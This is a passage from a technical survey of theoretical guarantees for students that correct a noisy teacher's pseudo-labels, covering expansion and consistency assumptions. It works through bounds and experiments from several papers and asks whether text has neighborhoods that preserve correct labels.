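The consistency loss R(G) counts an example if even one permitted alteration changes the student's answer. Suppose every picture has 1,000 permitted alterations, and the student gives 999 of them the same label as the picture. A random alteration changes the student's answer only one time in 1,000, but R(G) is 100 percent. With c = 5, a teacher error of 10 percent and 10 percent disagreement with the pseudo-labels, the bound of Wei and colleagues on this student's error is 255 percent, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100 percent. The bound is below the teacher's error only if R(G) is below 2 percent, which means that more than 98 percent of the examples must have no permitted alteration that changes the student's answer.

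Ordinary neural networks usually fall far short of this standard. An adversarial example is an input with a small change chosen to flip a network's answer, and researchers can find one near almost any picture unless the network was trained on such changes. Lang and colleagues point out that students correct pseudo-labels without this special training, and they cite experiments in which adding it helped little. They don't measure how many adversarial examples such students have, and the number depends on how wide B(x) is. But if adversarial examples are as common for these students as they usually are for ordinary networks, worst-case consistency can't explain the corrections that practitioners observe.

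### Weaker demands on the data and the teacher

*A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the assumptions about the data and the teacher but keeps the one about the student. It studies domain adaptation, where the teacher is trained on one dataset (the source) and the student has to classify another (the target) with a different mix of examples. It splits each class into subpopulations, such as breeds of dog, and requires expansion only within each subpopulation, with source and target examples pooled. The subpopulations therefore don't need to be linked to each other, however small they are.

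The teacher can be entirely wrong on the target. On the source part of each subpopulation, its most frequent answer must be the right one, ahead of every other answer by a margin of at least γ. Among all classifiers with R(G) ≤ μ, the student is the one that disagrees least with the teacher on the source. If sets of up to half of each subpopulation expand by a factor c above 1, the student's error on the target is at most

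max{(c+1)/(c−1), 3} · 8rμ/γ.

Here r is the largest ratio of a subpopulation's share of the target to its share of the source. If motorcycles make up 50 percent of the source and 90 percent of the target, r is at least 1.8.

The proof works with whole subpopulations. As in Theorem 3.6, splitting a subpopulation between two labels causes inconsistency, so the student must give almost all of it a single label, with exceptions that total at most max{(c+1)/(c−1), 3} · μ. Giving a whole subpopulation the wrong label increases the student's disagreement with the teacher by at least a fraction γ of that subpopulation's source examples. The student can therefore make this mistake only rarely, which is why γ is in the denominator.

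The bound has no term for the teacher's error. If source and target are the same, a more general version of the theorem halves the bound. A teacher that is right 60 percent of the time in every subpopulation of a two-class problem has γ = 0.2, and with c = 5 and μ = 0.5 percent the student's error is at most 30 percent. The theorem of Wei and colleagues doesn't cover a teacher this poor. For a teacher that is right 90 percent of the time, the bound is 7.5 percent, slightly worse than the 6.25 percent from the older theorem. A shift between source and target makes the bound much looser, and with r = 1.8 it is 27 percent for the same teacher.

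In return, the student has to meet a stricter condition. Wei and colleagues penalize inconsistency, while Cai and colleagues cap it at μ and still count an example as inconsistent if any single alteration changes its label. Their experiment doesn't enforce this cap. They adapted FixMatch, which compares predictions on weakly and strongly augmented copies of each picture, to a dataset whose source and target contain different subclasses of the same 30 classes. It reached 72.6 percent accuracy on the target, compared with 56.7 percent for training on the source alone and 64.0 percent for the better of two methods that match the source and target distributions. All the models started from features learned without labels, chosen so that related subclasses would lie close together. The result favors consistency training under this kind of shift, but it isn't evidence that the student was consistent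 in the worst case, because FixMatch tests only a sample of alterations.

### Expansion from right labels to wrong ones

Lang and colleagues changed the definition of expansion before they relaxed consistency. They also allowed the teacher to abstain. For example, a rule for film reviews could label a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and leave all other reviews unlabeled.

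Within each class, S is the set of examples that the teacher labels, and T is the set that it doesn't. S⁺ is the part of S with correct pseudo-labels, S⁻ is the part with wrong ones, and e is the share of S that is in S⁻. Any symmetric relation can define the neighborhood N(x), such as "is a paraphrase of" or "is close to in a network's internal representation".

Relative expansion compares shares of two different sets. A collection of subsets of B satisfies (ρ, q)-expansion into A if every set U in the collection that fills more than a share q of B has

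P(N(U) | A) > ρ · P(U | B).

The paper also uses c for this number, but the scale is different, so a separate symbol, ρ, avoids confusion. If the collection contains B itself, ρ can't exceed 1, because no neighborhood covers more than all of A. Suppose S⁺ has 800 examples, S⁻ has 200, and ρ = 0.8. A set of 600 correctly labeled examples is 75 percent of S⁺, so its neighbors must include more than 0.8 × 75 = 60 percent of S⁻, which is 120 examples.

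The collection is also limited to sets that some student can produce. Each classifier available to training defines one set, which contains the examples in S⁺ that it classifies correctly without giving any neighbor a different answer. Only these sets have to expand, so a set that no available classifier produces can have few neighbors without affecting the theorem. The assumption now depends on the type of student as well as the data, so the same data can satisfy it for one network and violate it for another.

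### The correction theorem

Let D(G) be the share of S on which the student disagrees with the pseudo-labels, and R₀(G) the share on which at least one neighbor gets a different answer. Theorem 4.1 has three conditions:

1. The teacher's error e is above 0 and below 1/2.
2. The sets of robust right answers in S⁺ satisfy (ρ, q)-expansion into S⁻, with q below ¾(1 − 2e).
3. The share of S on which the student disagrees with the pseudo-label, or is inconsistent, or both, is at most (1 − e + 3ρe)/4.

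The student's error on S is then at most

2e/(1−2e) · R₀(G) + D(G) + e(1 − 3ρ/2).

As an invented example, suppose e = 0.2, ρ = 0.8, D(G) = 0.2 and R₀(G) = 0. The limit in condition 3 is 0.32, so the student qualifies if q is below 0.45. Its error is at most 0 + 0.2 + 0.2 · (1 − 1.2) = 0.16, compared with 0.2 for the teacher.

In the 1,000 examples above, suppose the student is right on 700 of the 800 correctly labeled ones. Since it is consistent, it is also right on their neighbors, which make up at least 0.8 · 7/8, or 70 percent, of S⁻. It therefore disagrees with at least 140 wrong labels. It also disagrees with the labels on the 100 correctly labeled examples it gets wrong, so it has at least 240 disagreements in total, more than the 200 it is supposed to have.

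A student that is right on g examples in S⁺ is right on at least 0.2g in S⁻, so it disagrees with the pseudo-labels on at least 800 − g + 0.2g examples. If it disagrees on at most 200, g must be at least 750, and the student must be right on at least 0.2 × 750 = 150 examples in S⁻. It therefore makes at most 50 errors in each part, or 100 in all, which is an error rate of at most 10 percent.

Theorem 4.1 gives 16 percent because it simplifies a tighter result in the paper's appendix, Theorem B.1:

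Err(G) ≤ [D(G) − e(2ρ′ − 1) + 2ρ′e · R₀(G)] / (1 − 2ρ′e), where ρ′ = ρ/(1 − e + ρe).

This version replaces condition 3 with a limit of 1 − q − e and gives exactly 10 percent here. It also shows why fitting the pseudo-labels is still a sensible goal. In the invented case, each percentage point of disagreement that training removes lowers the bound by 1.5 points. But a fully consistent student must disagree with at least 16 percent of the pseudo-labels, because even if it is right on all of S⁺, it must also be right on at least 160 examples in S⁻. At that minimum, its error is at most 4 percent.

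A student that copies the teacher never disagrees with it, so some condition has to exclude such a student. If the copy is consistent at a correctly labeled example, it gives the right label to all of that example's neighbors in the class, so none of them can be in S⁻. The set of its robust right answers therefore has no neighbors in S⁻. If the copy is among the available students, expansion can hold only if this set contains at most a share q of S⁺. The copy is then inconsistent on the rest of S⁺, which violates condition 3. As in the older theory, a teacher that makes mistakes must also be inconsistent.

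Theorem 4.1 applies for any ρ above 0, but it doesn't always guarantee that the student's error is lower than the teacher's. When the student is fully consistent and D(G) = e, it guarantees this only if ρ is above 2/3. With e = 0.2, the tighter version lowers this threshold to about 0.57.

### Examples the teacher left unlabeled

Theorem 4.2 covers coverage expansion, the student's accuracy on T. Now R₀(G) refers to T, while D(G) still refers to S. The teacher's error is again below 1/2, and the conditions are as follows:

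1. The sets of robust mistakes that available students make on T satisfy (ρ, q)-expansion into S⁺.
2. The sets of robust right answers on T satisfy (ρ, q)-expansion into S⁻.
3. D(G) + R₀(G) is below ρ(1 − q − e).

The student's error on T is then at most

(1 + e/(1−2e)) · R₀(G) + max{ q, (D(G) − ρe) / (ρ(1−2e)) }.

With the numbers of the invented case and a small q, the second term is 0.04/0.48, so the error is at most 8.3 percent on examples for which the student saw no label. Let p be the student's error on T. The neighbors of the examples it gets wrong there make up at least a share 0.8p of the 800 correctly labeled examples, and a consistent student gets those neighbors wrong too. The neighbors of the examples it gets right make up at least a share 0.8(1 − p) of the 200 wrongly labeled ones, and it gets those right. The student disagrees with the labels on both sets of neighbors, which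 gives at least 640p + 160(1 − p) = 160 + 480p disagreements. There are only 200 disagreements, so p is at most 1/12.

Assuming expansion into the wrongly labeled set makes the bound much tighter. It guarantees that even a perfect student has 160 disagreements, which leaves only 40 that could come from mistakes. A weaker theorem in the appendix assumes only expansion from T into S⁺, and in this example it allows an error of 31 percent.

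Co-training with two independent views is a special case of Theorems B.1 and 4.2. If two examples are neighbors whenever they share the view the student sees, the student is automatically consistent. Independence then gives ρ = 1 and q = 0, and both bounds reduce to (D(G) − e)/(1 − 2e), which is Blum and Mitchell's result.

### From every neighbor to most neighbors

Both theorems require that no neighbor receives a different answer. Lang and colleagues relax this requirement. The student is η-robust at x if the chance that a random neighbor of x gets a different label from x is at most η, so η = 0 is the old requirement. Let R_η(G) be the share of examples at which the student is not η-robust. If we treat the alterations of an example as its neighbors, the student from the start of this section, with one bad alteration in a thousand, has R_η(G) = 0 for any η of at least 0.001.

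Average consistency is enough because, if a student gives a random example and a random neighbor different labels with probability δ, then R_η(G) is at most δ/η by Markov's inequality.

Allowing a few inconsistent neighbors creates a problem for the proof, because the student's right answers then spread only along links on which it is consistent, and the inconsistent links could be exactly those that lead to wrongly labeled examples. Robust expansion therefore requires a set to still expand after losing any share η of its links, measured by weight. A link's weight is the product of the two neighbors' probabilities. The robust neighborhood size of U in A is the smallest value of P(V | A) among all sets V that account for at least 1 − η of the weight of U's links. The condition is the same as before, with this quantity in place of P(N(U) | A).

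Theorem 4.3 extends both theorems to students that are only consistent on average, with robust expansion replacing expansion and R_η(G) replacing R₀(G). Every example may have adversarial neighbors, as long as they are few.

A larger η makes R_η(G) smaller but also lowers ρ, because V can omit more links. η is a share of all of a set's links, including the harmless ones between correctly labeled examples. Suppose in the invented case that a fifth of each set's link weight leads to S⁻ and is spread evenly over the examples it reaches. Then η must be below 0.2, or V could omit all of S⁻ and the robust expansion would be 0. At η = 0.05, V can omit a quarter of the links to S⁻, and ρ falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

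If the student differs from a random neighbor 1 percent of the time, Markov's inequality with η = 0.05 allows 20 percent of the examples to fail. Theorem B.1 then gives a bound of about 26 percent, which is worse than the teacher's error. No other value of η brings the bound below 20 percent. The average inconsistency has to fall to about 0.3 percent before the theorem guarantees any correction.

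But Markov's inequality gives a bound for the worst possible distribution of the inconsistency. If the same 1 percent is spread evenly, so that each example disagrees with 1 percent of its neighbors, then η = 0.01 gives R_η(G) = 0 and ρ = 0.76, and the bound is about 12 percent. So we can conclude little from an average alone unless it is very low, and measuring R_η(G) directly would be more informative.

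### What changed from the older theorem

The two theories count links in opposite directions. The proof of Wei and colleagues starts with mistakes that the student shares with the teacher and requires them to have enough correctly labeled neighbors. Stated as relative expansion, sets in S⁻ must expand into S⁺ with ρ above e/(1−e), which is 0.25 for a teacher error of 20 percent. The proof of Lang and colleagues starts with right answers and requires them to expand into S⁻, with any ρ above 0. The direction matters in practice because, when Lang and colleagues measured expansion on film reviews, the expansion from wrong labels to right ones was too small in one of the two classes.

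Appendix C.2 restates the additive version of the older theorem in these terms and compares it with the paper's own. The older bound doesn't contain the amount of expansion, which appears only in the conditions or in the weights of the training objective. The older bound multiplies the inconsistent share by 2, while Theorem 4.1 multiplies it by 2e/(1−2e), which is smaller when the teacher's error, e, is below 1/3. At an error of 20 percent, the factor in Theorem 4.1 is 0.67.

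The older result also applies to fewer students. With q = 0, a student qualifies only if its disagreements and inconsistent examples together make up no more than a share e. Under independent views, e is the lowest disagreement any student can reach, so only an exact minimizer qualifies. Training on a finite sample can't guarantee one. The appendix also extends the older bound to students that are consistent on average, so this extension doesn't depend on the new direction of expansion.

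The theorems differ even more on coverage. The older one requires pseudo-labels on at least two-thirds of the examples, while Lang and colleagues set no minimum. A rule that labels 5 percent of reviews can qualify if the other 95 percent expand into that 5 percent.

Neither new bound contains μ, but separation still matters because it affects the student's consistency. If an example and its neighbor have different true labels, a student can't be consistent and also label both correctly. A perfectly accurate student therefore has R₀(G) at least as large as the share of examples with a neighbor in another class. In the invented case, Theorem 4.1 still guarantees a correction only if R₀(G) is below 6 percent, and Theorem B.1 only if it is below 20 percent. Average consistency also loosens the separation requirement, because an accurate student counts as inconsistent on an example only if more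 than a share η of its neighbors belong to other classes.

### Later uses of the assumption

Several later papers use expansion in other settings. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) proves another theorem based on robust expansion and η-robust students. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) applies both theorems of Lang and colleagues to discarding doubtful labels. Discarding them lowers the teacher's error e but moves examples from S to T. If the filter is strict, the examples left in S may no longer resemble those in T, and the expansion from T into S that Theorem 4.2 needs may not hold.

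*Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) replaces the fixed factor c with a function that may fall as the set grows. For example, if the neighborhood of a ball of radius l in d dimensions is the ball of radius l + 1, the neighborhood has ((l+1)/l)^d times the original ball's volume. In ten dimensions, this factor is 2.6 for l = 10 and 1.1 for l = 100. Small error sets may therefore expand much more than large ones, which favors accurate teachers.

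Other papers still use the older form. *Sampling Control for Imbalanced Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) cites the theorem with c above 3 as a reason to train on pseudo-labels for rare classes, which some methods discard as too noisy. But a class with very noisy labels may exceed the theorem's limit of 1/3. *COSMOS* (2026) assumes the same kind of expansion for federated learning in which participants train their own models and share only pseudo-labels with a central server.

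Worst-case consistency is still used too. *DC-W2S* (2026) trains models to score the individual steps of an argument in biology, and it proves a generalization bound for a loss that takes the worst value over each step's neighborhood.

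## Have the two assumptions been observed in real data?

Expansion is hard to measure because the neighbors of an example are almost never in the dataset and the condition applies to a very large number of sets. Wei and colleagues tested expansion on computer-generated images, and Lang and colleagues on film reviews. Both groups created neighbors but examined only a handful of sets.

### Expansion among generated images

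Wei and colleagues used BigGAN, a neural network that turns a random vector and a requested class into a picture. Because BigGAN can generate new pictures, they could search for neighbors in the whole population rather than in a fixed sample. They defined ten broad classes, such as dog, car and fungus, and trained a classifier on 1,000 generated pictures of each. It reached 93.74 percent accuracy on other pictures, so its error set has a probability of 0.0626.

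To estimate the size of this set's neighborhood, they generated 200 more pictures per class and looked for a misclassified picture near each one. They started from the random vector z behind the picture x and adjusted it in 2,000 steps of gradient descent to minimize

‖x − M(z)‖² − 10 · ℓ(F(M(z)), y),

where M is the generator, F the classifier, y the class of x and ℓ the cross-entropy loss. The first term keeps the new picture close to x, and the second pushes the classifier away from the right answer.

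For 20 percent of the pictures, the search found a misclassified picture within a distance of 19.765. If r is half that distance, each of these pictures is a neighbor of a misclassified one, so the error set's neighborhood has a probability of about 0.2, which means the set expands by a factor of about 3.2. The neighborhood includes the errors, so the correctly classified neighbors have a probability of about 0.14, a little more than twice that of the errors.

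This factor depends on the distance, since a larger distance would have brought in more neighbors. Wei and colleagues equate a distance of 19.765 with an average change of 0.024 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. That figure matches the squared distance divided by the number of pixels. The root-mean-square change in a single color value is about 0.09, so the neighbors differ more than the smaller figure suggests. The researchers found that the neighbors looked very similar, but they did not measure the separation error μ at this distance. Even if every relevant set grew by a factor of 3.2, the theorem would guarantee an improvement on this teacher only if μ were below about 0.2 percent, a rate too low to establish by looking at examples.

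The test also covers only one set, pooled over all ten classes. The theorem requires growth by a factor above 3 within each class, for every set up to the size of the teacher's errors on its worst class. If the classifier mistakes one kind of truck for a car, and these trucks have few correctly classified neighbors, the pooled figure could still be 3.2. Gradient descent may have missed some neighbors of the error set, so 3.2 isn't an upper limit on c either.

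Wei and colleagues then used the classifier as a teacher for 10,000 new pictures per class. They trained the student with virtual adversarial training (VAT), which finds the small change to an input that shifts the student's prediction the most and adds a consistency penalty for that shift. The student reached 95.69 percent accuracy, so its error was 4.31 percent, almost a third lower than the teacher's 6.26 percent.

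They also tested the student on the misclassified pictures from the search. They left out pictures within a distance of 1 of their starting points, to exclude cases where the classifier had already been wrong about the starting picture. The teacher got all the remaining pictures wrong by construction, and the student got 67.27 percent right. It corrected more of the pictures close to their starting points than of those farther away. Neither these pictures nor their starting points were in the student's training data, so the corrections carried over to new examples.

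This is what we'd expect if correctly labeled neighbors outweigh wrong labels, but a simpler explanation is that the search selected pictures that one particular classifier gets wrong, and another classifier may get many of them right for unrelated reasons. Pictures that needed less change are also probably easier for any classifier. The experiment did not include a student trained without the consistency penalty, which would have helped tell these explanations apart.

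### What the consistency term adds

Wei and colleagues compared students with and without the penalty in domain adaptation. The table shows target accuracy for three of their six pairs of source and target datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, MNIST-M has the same digits on colored backgrounds, and SVHN contains house numbers photographed from the street. STL-10 and CIFAR-10 contain photographs of animals and vehicles.

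| Training | MNIST → MNIST-M | SVHN → MNIST | STL-10 → CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, trained on the source only | 57.3% | 85.4% | 58.7% |
| Student, pseudo-labels only | 60.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |
| + VAT | 79.8% | 97.6% | 62.3% |
| + changes to hidden layers | 81.4% | 97.9% | 63.9% |
| + ignoring some pseudo-labels | 93.8% | 98.9% | 67.0% |
| Consistency without pseudo-labels | 28.9% | 83.2% | 67.6% |

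VAT added 19.1 points on MNIST-M, 5.3 on MNIST and 0.3 on CIFAR-10. On the three pairs not shown, it added between 2.8 and 4.8 points. Most of these figures come from a single run, and all are based on the best accuracy reached during training, measured on the same target data the researchers used to choose the settings. The 0.3-point gain could therefore be noise, but the 19.1-point gain is too large to dismiss as noise.

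The fifth row addresses a weakness of VAT. When the student doesn't fit a pseudo-label, the cross-entropy loss keeps it from becoming confident in another answer, so small changes to the image can still flip its prediction. This affects the examples on which a good student should disagree with the teacher. Wei and colleagues therefore let the student ignore a growing share of the pseudo-labels with the highest loss, and instead rewarded it for making confident predictions on those examples. This added another 12.4 points on MNIST-M.

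These gains are consistent with the idea behind the theory, but the theorem doesn't cover all of them. On three of the six pairs, the teacher's overall error is above 1/3, so at least one class must exceed the theorem's limit. Those three include MNIST-M, where VAT produced its largest gain. Students trained on pseudo-labels alone also beat the teacher on all six pairs, by 2.5 to 7.9 points. They were trained without a penalty for inconsistency, so something else in the network or its training must have contributed to their improvement.

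Consistency alone was usually not enough. The model in the last row was trained on the labeled source images and on the consistency and confidence of its predictions for the target, but without pseudo-labels. It did worse than the teacher on five of the six pairs. On the sixth, CIFAR-10, it beat every student trained on pseudo-labels.

The comparison supports the training objective. It is weaker evidence for the assumptions, because the researchers measured neither c nor μ on these datasets.

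### A word-counting teacher for film reviews

Lang and colleagues measured relative expansion on IMDb, a dataset of 50,000 film reviews, half of them positive. Their teacher is the rule that labels a review by whether "incredible" or "horrible" occurs more often in it. The rule labels only 6 percent of the reviews. Among those, it mislabels 11 percent of the negative reviews and 33 percent of the positive ones.

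The student is a linear classifier whose input comes from SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that maps texts with similar meanings to similar vectors. The student's training has no consistency penalty, so any consistency must come from the vectors and from ordinary measures against overfitting, such as stopping training when the student's agreement with held-out pseudo-labels no longer improves.

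The choice of student makes a large difference. A linear classifier given only word counts matched the teacher's accuracy exactly on the covered reviews and labeled every other review negative. The SentenceBERT student, trained on the same pseudo-labels, classified 81.8 percent of all test reviews correctly, compared with 89.4 percent for the same kind of classifier trained on true labels.

Lang and colleagues created neighbors by paraphrasing the reviews. Suppose a negative review calls a film "an incredible burden", and the word "incredible" leads the teacher to label it positive. A paraphrase model that can't produce "incredible" or "horrible" first turns the phrase into "a burden". GPT-4 then rewrites a sentence to include the word that matches the true label, giving "a horrible burden". The first rewrite is a neighbor among the unlabeled reviews (T), and the second is one among the correctly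 labeled reviews (S⁺).

A classifier trained on true labels then rejects rewrites that seem to have changed from positive to negative or the reverse. The researchers used this filter to enforce separation as far as they could, so the experiment doesn't show how often an unfiltered paraphrase would change the true label. The filter is also imperfect, since a classifier of this kind is wrong on 10.6 percent of reviews.

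### Estimating relative expansion

The theorem for covered reviews concerns expansion from right answers in S⁺ into the wrongly labeled reviews, S⁻. For a set U in S⁺, one would ideally find every review in S⁻ that has a neighbor in U. Lang and colleagues instead use a neighbor oracle, a procedure n that returns one neighbor n(x) in S⁺ for each review x in S⁻. Here it is the paraphrasing procedure. Their estimate for U is

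ρ̂(U) = (share of S⁻ with n(x) in U) / (share of S⁺ in U).

If n(x) is in U, then x is a neighbor of U. But x may also have neighbors in U that the oracle didn't return, so the estimate for a given set tends to be too low. Suppose each review in S⁻ has ten possible rewrites, each with an independent 50 percent chance of being in U. The oracle-based estimate would be that about half of S⁻ is in the neighborhood of U, when almost all of it is.

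The relative expansion ρ is the smallest ratio over all sets that available students can produce. Checking every subset of the data exactly is coNP-complete, so no efficient method is known, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Lang and colleagues leave open whether the smaller collection of sets from available students is easier to check. In practice, they trained the student five times, each time on a random 80 percent of the covered training reviews. Each trained student defines one set, and they report the smallest of the five ratios.

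That search tends to make the estimate too high, because a student outside these five may define a set that expands less, while the oracle makes it too low. The reported value could therefore be above or below the true one, and the experiment doesn't show which error is larger.

A further error comes from the limited number of reviews. Theorem 5.1 bounds how much the estimates can exceed their population values, for all sets in the collection at once. In its formal version, the largest excess is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

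4(4 + √γ) · √( [v · log(2em/v) + log(8/δ)] / (n₁q̄²) ), with γ = n₂q̄/n₁.

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of sampled reviews from S⁻ and S⁺, m is their sum, q̄ is the smallest share of S⁺ that any set in the collection fills, and e is the base of natural logarithms. The VC dimension, v, measures how many different labelings the student can produce.

The theorem shows that a large enough sample makes it possible to check expansion, if computing time is no obstacle. The IMDb sample is far too small. Its test set has about 1,000 covered negative reviews, of which the teacher mislabels roughly 105. The SentenceBERT vectors have 768 entries, so v is at most 769. The formula then allows an excess of about 100, while relative expansion can hardly be above 1, so the theorem gives no assurance about the measured numbers.

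### What the review experiment found

| Covered reviews | Negative (label 0) | Positive (label 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated relative expansion, ρ | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Teacher's error, e | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Student's disagreement with the teacher, D | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Bound on the student's error | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student's error | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The bounds come from Theorem B.1, which uses ρ′ = ρ/(1 − e + ρe). For negative reviews, ρ′ is 0.848/(0.89 + 0.093) = 0.862. Lang and colleagues ignore the term for inconsistent examples, so the bound is

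(0.12 − 0.11 × 0.725) / (1 − 2 × 0.862 × 0.11) = 0.040/0.810 = 0.05.

For positive reviews, ρ′ is 0.497/(0.67 + 0.164) = 0.596, and the bound is

(0.29 − 0.33 × 0.192) / (1 − 2 × 0.596 × 0.33) = 0.227/0.607 = 0.37.

For negative reviews, the bound is below the teacher's error, and the student did correct the teacher. For positive reviews, the bound is 0.37, which is above the teacher's error, and the student did slightly worse than the teacher. Lang and colleagues conclude that their theory can distinguish the two cases. But a bound above the teacher's error allows the student to do either better or worse than the teacher, so only the negative reviews test the theory.

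The student's errors in the table are also the worst of five runs. Its average accuracy on the covered positive reviews was 69.1 percent (standard deviation 4.6 points), compared with 67.1 percent for the teacher, so the student did not consistently make these labels worse. On the negative reviews, the improvement was larger and varied less between runs, from 89.5 percent for the teacher to 95.5 percent for the student (standard deviation 1.4 points).

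With only two labels, each disagreement between student and teacher either corrects an error or adds one. If the student corrects the teacher on a share k of reviews, the remaining D − k disagreements are new mistakes and e − k of the teacher's errors survive, so the student's error is e + D − 2k. The table implies that the student fixed about 9.5 of the teacher's 11 points of error on negative reviews and added 2.5. On positive reviews, it fixed about 13.5 of 33 points and added 15.5. These figures are approximate because the highest disagreement and the highest error may come from different runs.

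The same calculation shows why the bounds are so close to the actual errors. If we ignore consistency, n(x) is in U exactly when the student classifies the rewritten review correctly. The estimate of ρ is then the student's accuracy on the rewritten versions of S⁻ divided by its accuracy on S⁺. If the student also gives each rewritten review the same label as the original, the numerator is its accuracy on S⁻ itself. With that value of ρ, the bound in Theorem B.1 reduces algebraically to the student's actual error.

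The figures come close to this case. On negative reviews, the split above implies that the student was right on about 86 percent of S⁻ and 97 percent of S⁺, a ratio of 0.89, compared with the estimated 0.848. On positive reviews, the ratio is 0.53, compared with 0.497. So the close match between bound and error mainly indicates that the student was about as accurate on the rewritten reviews as on the originals, which is useful evidence of consistency under this kind of paraphrase. The bound is not an independent prediction of the student's error, because the estimate already uses the student's accuracy on versions of the same reviews, judged against their true labels.

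Ignoring inconsistent examples makes little difference for the covered negative reviews. Each percentage point of inconsistency would raise the bound by about 0.23 points, so the theorem would still guarantee a correction if up to about 26 percent of the reviews were inconsistent.

The unlabeled negative reviews leave less room for inconsistency. Lang and colleagues estimated a relative expansion of 0.16 from the student's mistakes on these reviews into S⁺, and of 0.98 from its correct answers into S⁻. The theorem for unlabeled examples applies only if the student's disagreement plus its inconsistency is below 0.16 × 0.89, or 0.142. The disagreement alone is 0.12, so the theorem allows inconsistency on at most about 2 percent of these reviews, even if sets of every size expand. The researchers didn't check whether the student met this limit. Their bound on its error here is 0.37, and the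 worst error they observed was 0.16. For unlabeled positive reviews, the bound is 0.33 and the worst error was 0.29. All four values are below 0.5, the error expected from guessing.

Lang and colleagues also tested the older theory's requirement that sets in S⁻ expand into S⁺ with ρ above e/(1 − e). They estimated ρ at 0.17 on negative reviews, above the required 0.12, but at 0.32 on positive reviews, below the required 0.49. The result on positive reviews counts against the older theory for paraphrase neighborhoods but doesn't refute it, because the oracle may have missed enough neighbors to account for the gap.

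### Overlap density

Both experiments required knowing which examples the teacher had mislabeled. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* proposes a related quantity, overlap density, that can be estimated without true labels. It is the share of overlapping examples in the data, meaning those that contain both easy patterns, which a weak teacher can use, and hard patterns, which only a stronger student can learn.

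Suppose the teacher recognizes only the word "horrible". It correctly labels reviews that contain both "horrible" and a mention of leaving the cinema early, and from these the student can learn that leaving early is a sign of a bad film. The student can then classify reviews that mention only leaving early, where the teacher is unreliable. In terms of expansion, the correctly labeled reviews that contain both signs need to have neighbors among the mislabeled reviews that contain only the hard pattern, leaving early.

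The paper's Theorem 4.1 assumes this kind of expansion. Let ε₂ be the teacher's error on examples with only the hard pattern, D₂ the student's disagreement with the teacher there, and D₁ its disagreement on correctly labeled overlapping examples. For a fully consistent student, the error on the hard-only examples is at most

D₂ + ε₂ − 2ρε₂(1 − D₁).

If ε₂ and D₂ are both 0.4, ρ is 0.8 and D₁ is 0.1, the student is right on 90 percent of the correctly labeled overlapping examples. At least 72 percent of the teacher's mistakes are neighbors of those examples, and a consistent student corrects these mistakes. The student's error is then at most 0.224, compared with 0.4 for the teacher.

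The method for finding overlapping examples first sets aside the examples on which the teacher has low confidence, assuming that they contain only hard patterns. It then compares each remaining example's vector with the vectors of those set aside, and counts the example as overlapping if the largest inner product is high enough. An automatic procedure sets both thresholds where it detects a change in the distribution of the scores. The first step fails when the teacher is confidently wrong, because it leaves the mistake among the examples that the teacher supposedly understands.

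*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* varies how much overlapping data the student receives. In some experiments, a weaker pretrained model labels data for a stronger one. In others, the teacher combines several simple labeling rules. The paper reports that, in both settings, students surpassed their teachers where overlap density was high. On synthetic data, students with very few overlapping examples sometimes failed to learn even the easy pattern. As the share of overlapping examples rose, students improved sharply and approached the accuracy of a student trained on true labels.

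This is indirect evidence for expansion. The bound contains only rates within each group of examples, so the overlap density does not appear in it. More overlapping examples also give the student more correctly labeled data for learning the hard pattern, which would help even if ρ stayed the same.

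## Do texts have neighborhoods that preserve correctness?

Wei and colleagues could create neighbors of a picture by changing its pixels slightly, and a picture of a dog would still show a dog. Text can't be changed as slightly, because the smallest possible edit is to a character or a word, and changing a single digit can make a right answer wrong. Whether expansion and separation can both hold for text depends on which texts count as neighbors and on what the label is.

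For a language model, each example can be a question alone or a question paired with a proposed answer. If the examples are questions, the true label is the correct answer, the pseudo-label is the teacher's answer, and neighbors should have the same correct answer. If they are pairs, the true label is "right" or "wrong", the pseudo-label is the teacher's verdict, and neighbors should be both right or both wrong. The table lists four possible neighborhoods. The third compares embeddings, such as the vectors that SentenceBERT computes. The last applies only to the pairs.

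| Neighbors are texts that | Expansion requires that | Separation requires that |
|---|---|---|
| differ in a few words | the teacher's mistakes are a few words away from many texts it labels correctly | the changed words rarely affect the true label |
| paraphrase each other | the teacher is right about enough other wordings | paraphrasing rarely changes anything the label depends on |
| are close in an embedding space | mistakes lie near correctly labeled texts of the same class | texts with different labels are farther apart than the chosen distance |
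| reach the same final result | the teacher judges enough other answers with that result correctly | the true label depends only on the result |

The two assumptions conflict most clearly if neighbors must have exactly the same meaning. A label that depends on meaning then can't change between neighbors, so μ is 0. But the set of all texts with one meaning also has no neighbors outside it, so if a class contains many meanings, this set has an expansion factor of 1.

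To link texts with different meanings, the neighborhood has to allow changes of meaning that don't affect the label. Many changes preserve sentiment, because a review can be about another film with other actors and still be negative. Far fewer preserve the correct answer to a specific question.

### Small edits that change the true label

Suppose the right answer to a question about a child's medicine is "Give 15 mg". Changing one digit gives "Give 75 mg", which is wrong, so separation fails if neighbors may differ in one character. A rule that keeps all numbers unchanged prevents this but limits expansion. Every neighbor of "Give 75 mg" then also recommends 75 mg, so a teacher that mistakenly accepts that answer probably accepts its neighbors too. The teacher might reject 7,500 mg, so allowing that answer as a neighbor could give the mistake a correctly labeled neighbor. But a rule that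 allows 75 to change to 7,500 also allows it to change to 15, so separation fails again.

Negation causes the same problem. Deleting "not" from "Do not take this with alcohol" reverses the advice and leaves every other word in place.

A tiny change to a long proof can make much of it incorrect. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking mathematical proofs step by step, grades a step as incorrect if it depends on an incorrect earlier one. A wrong sign in step 3 of a 60-step proof can therefore invalidate most of what follows, even if the wording of the other 59 steps stays the same. A neighborhood that lets 2 percent of the words change would include the faulty version, since 2 percent of a 3,000-word proof is 60 words.

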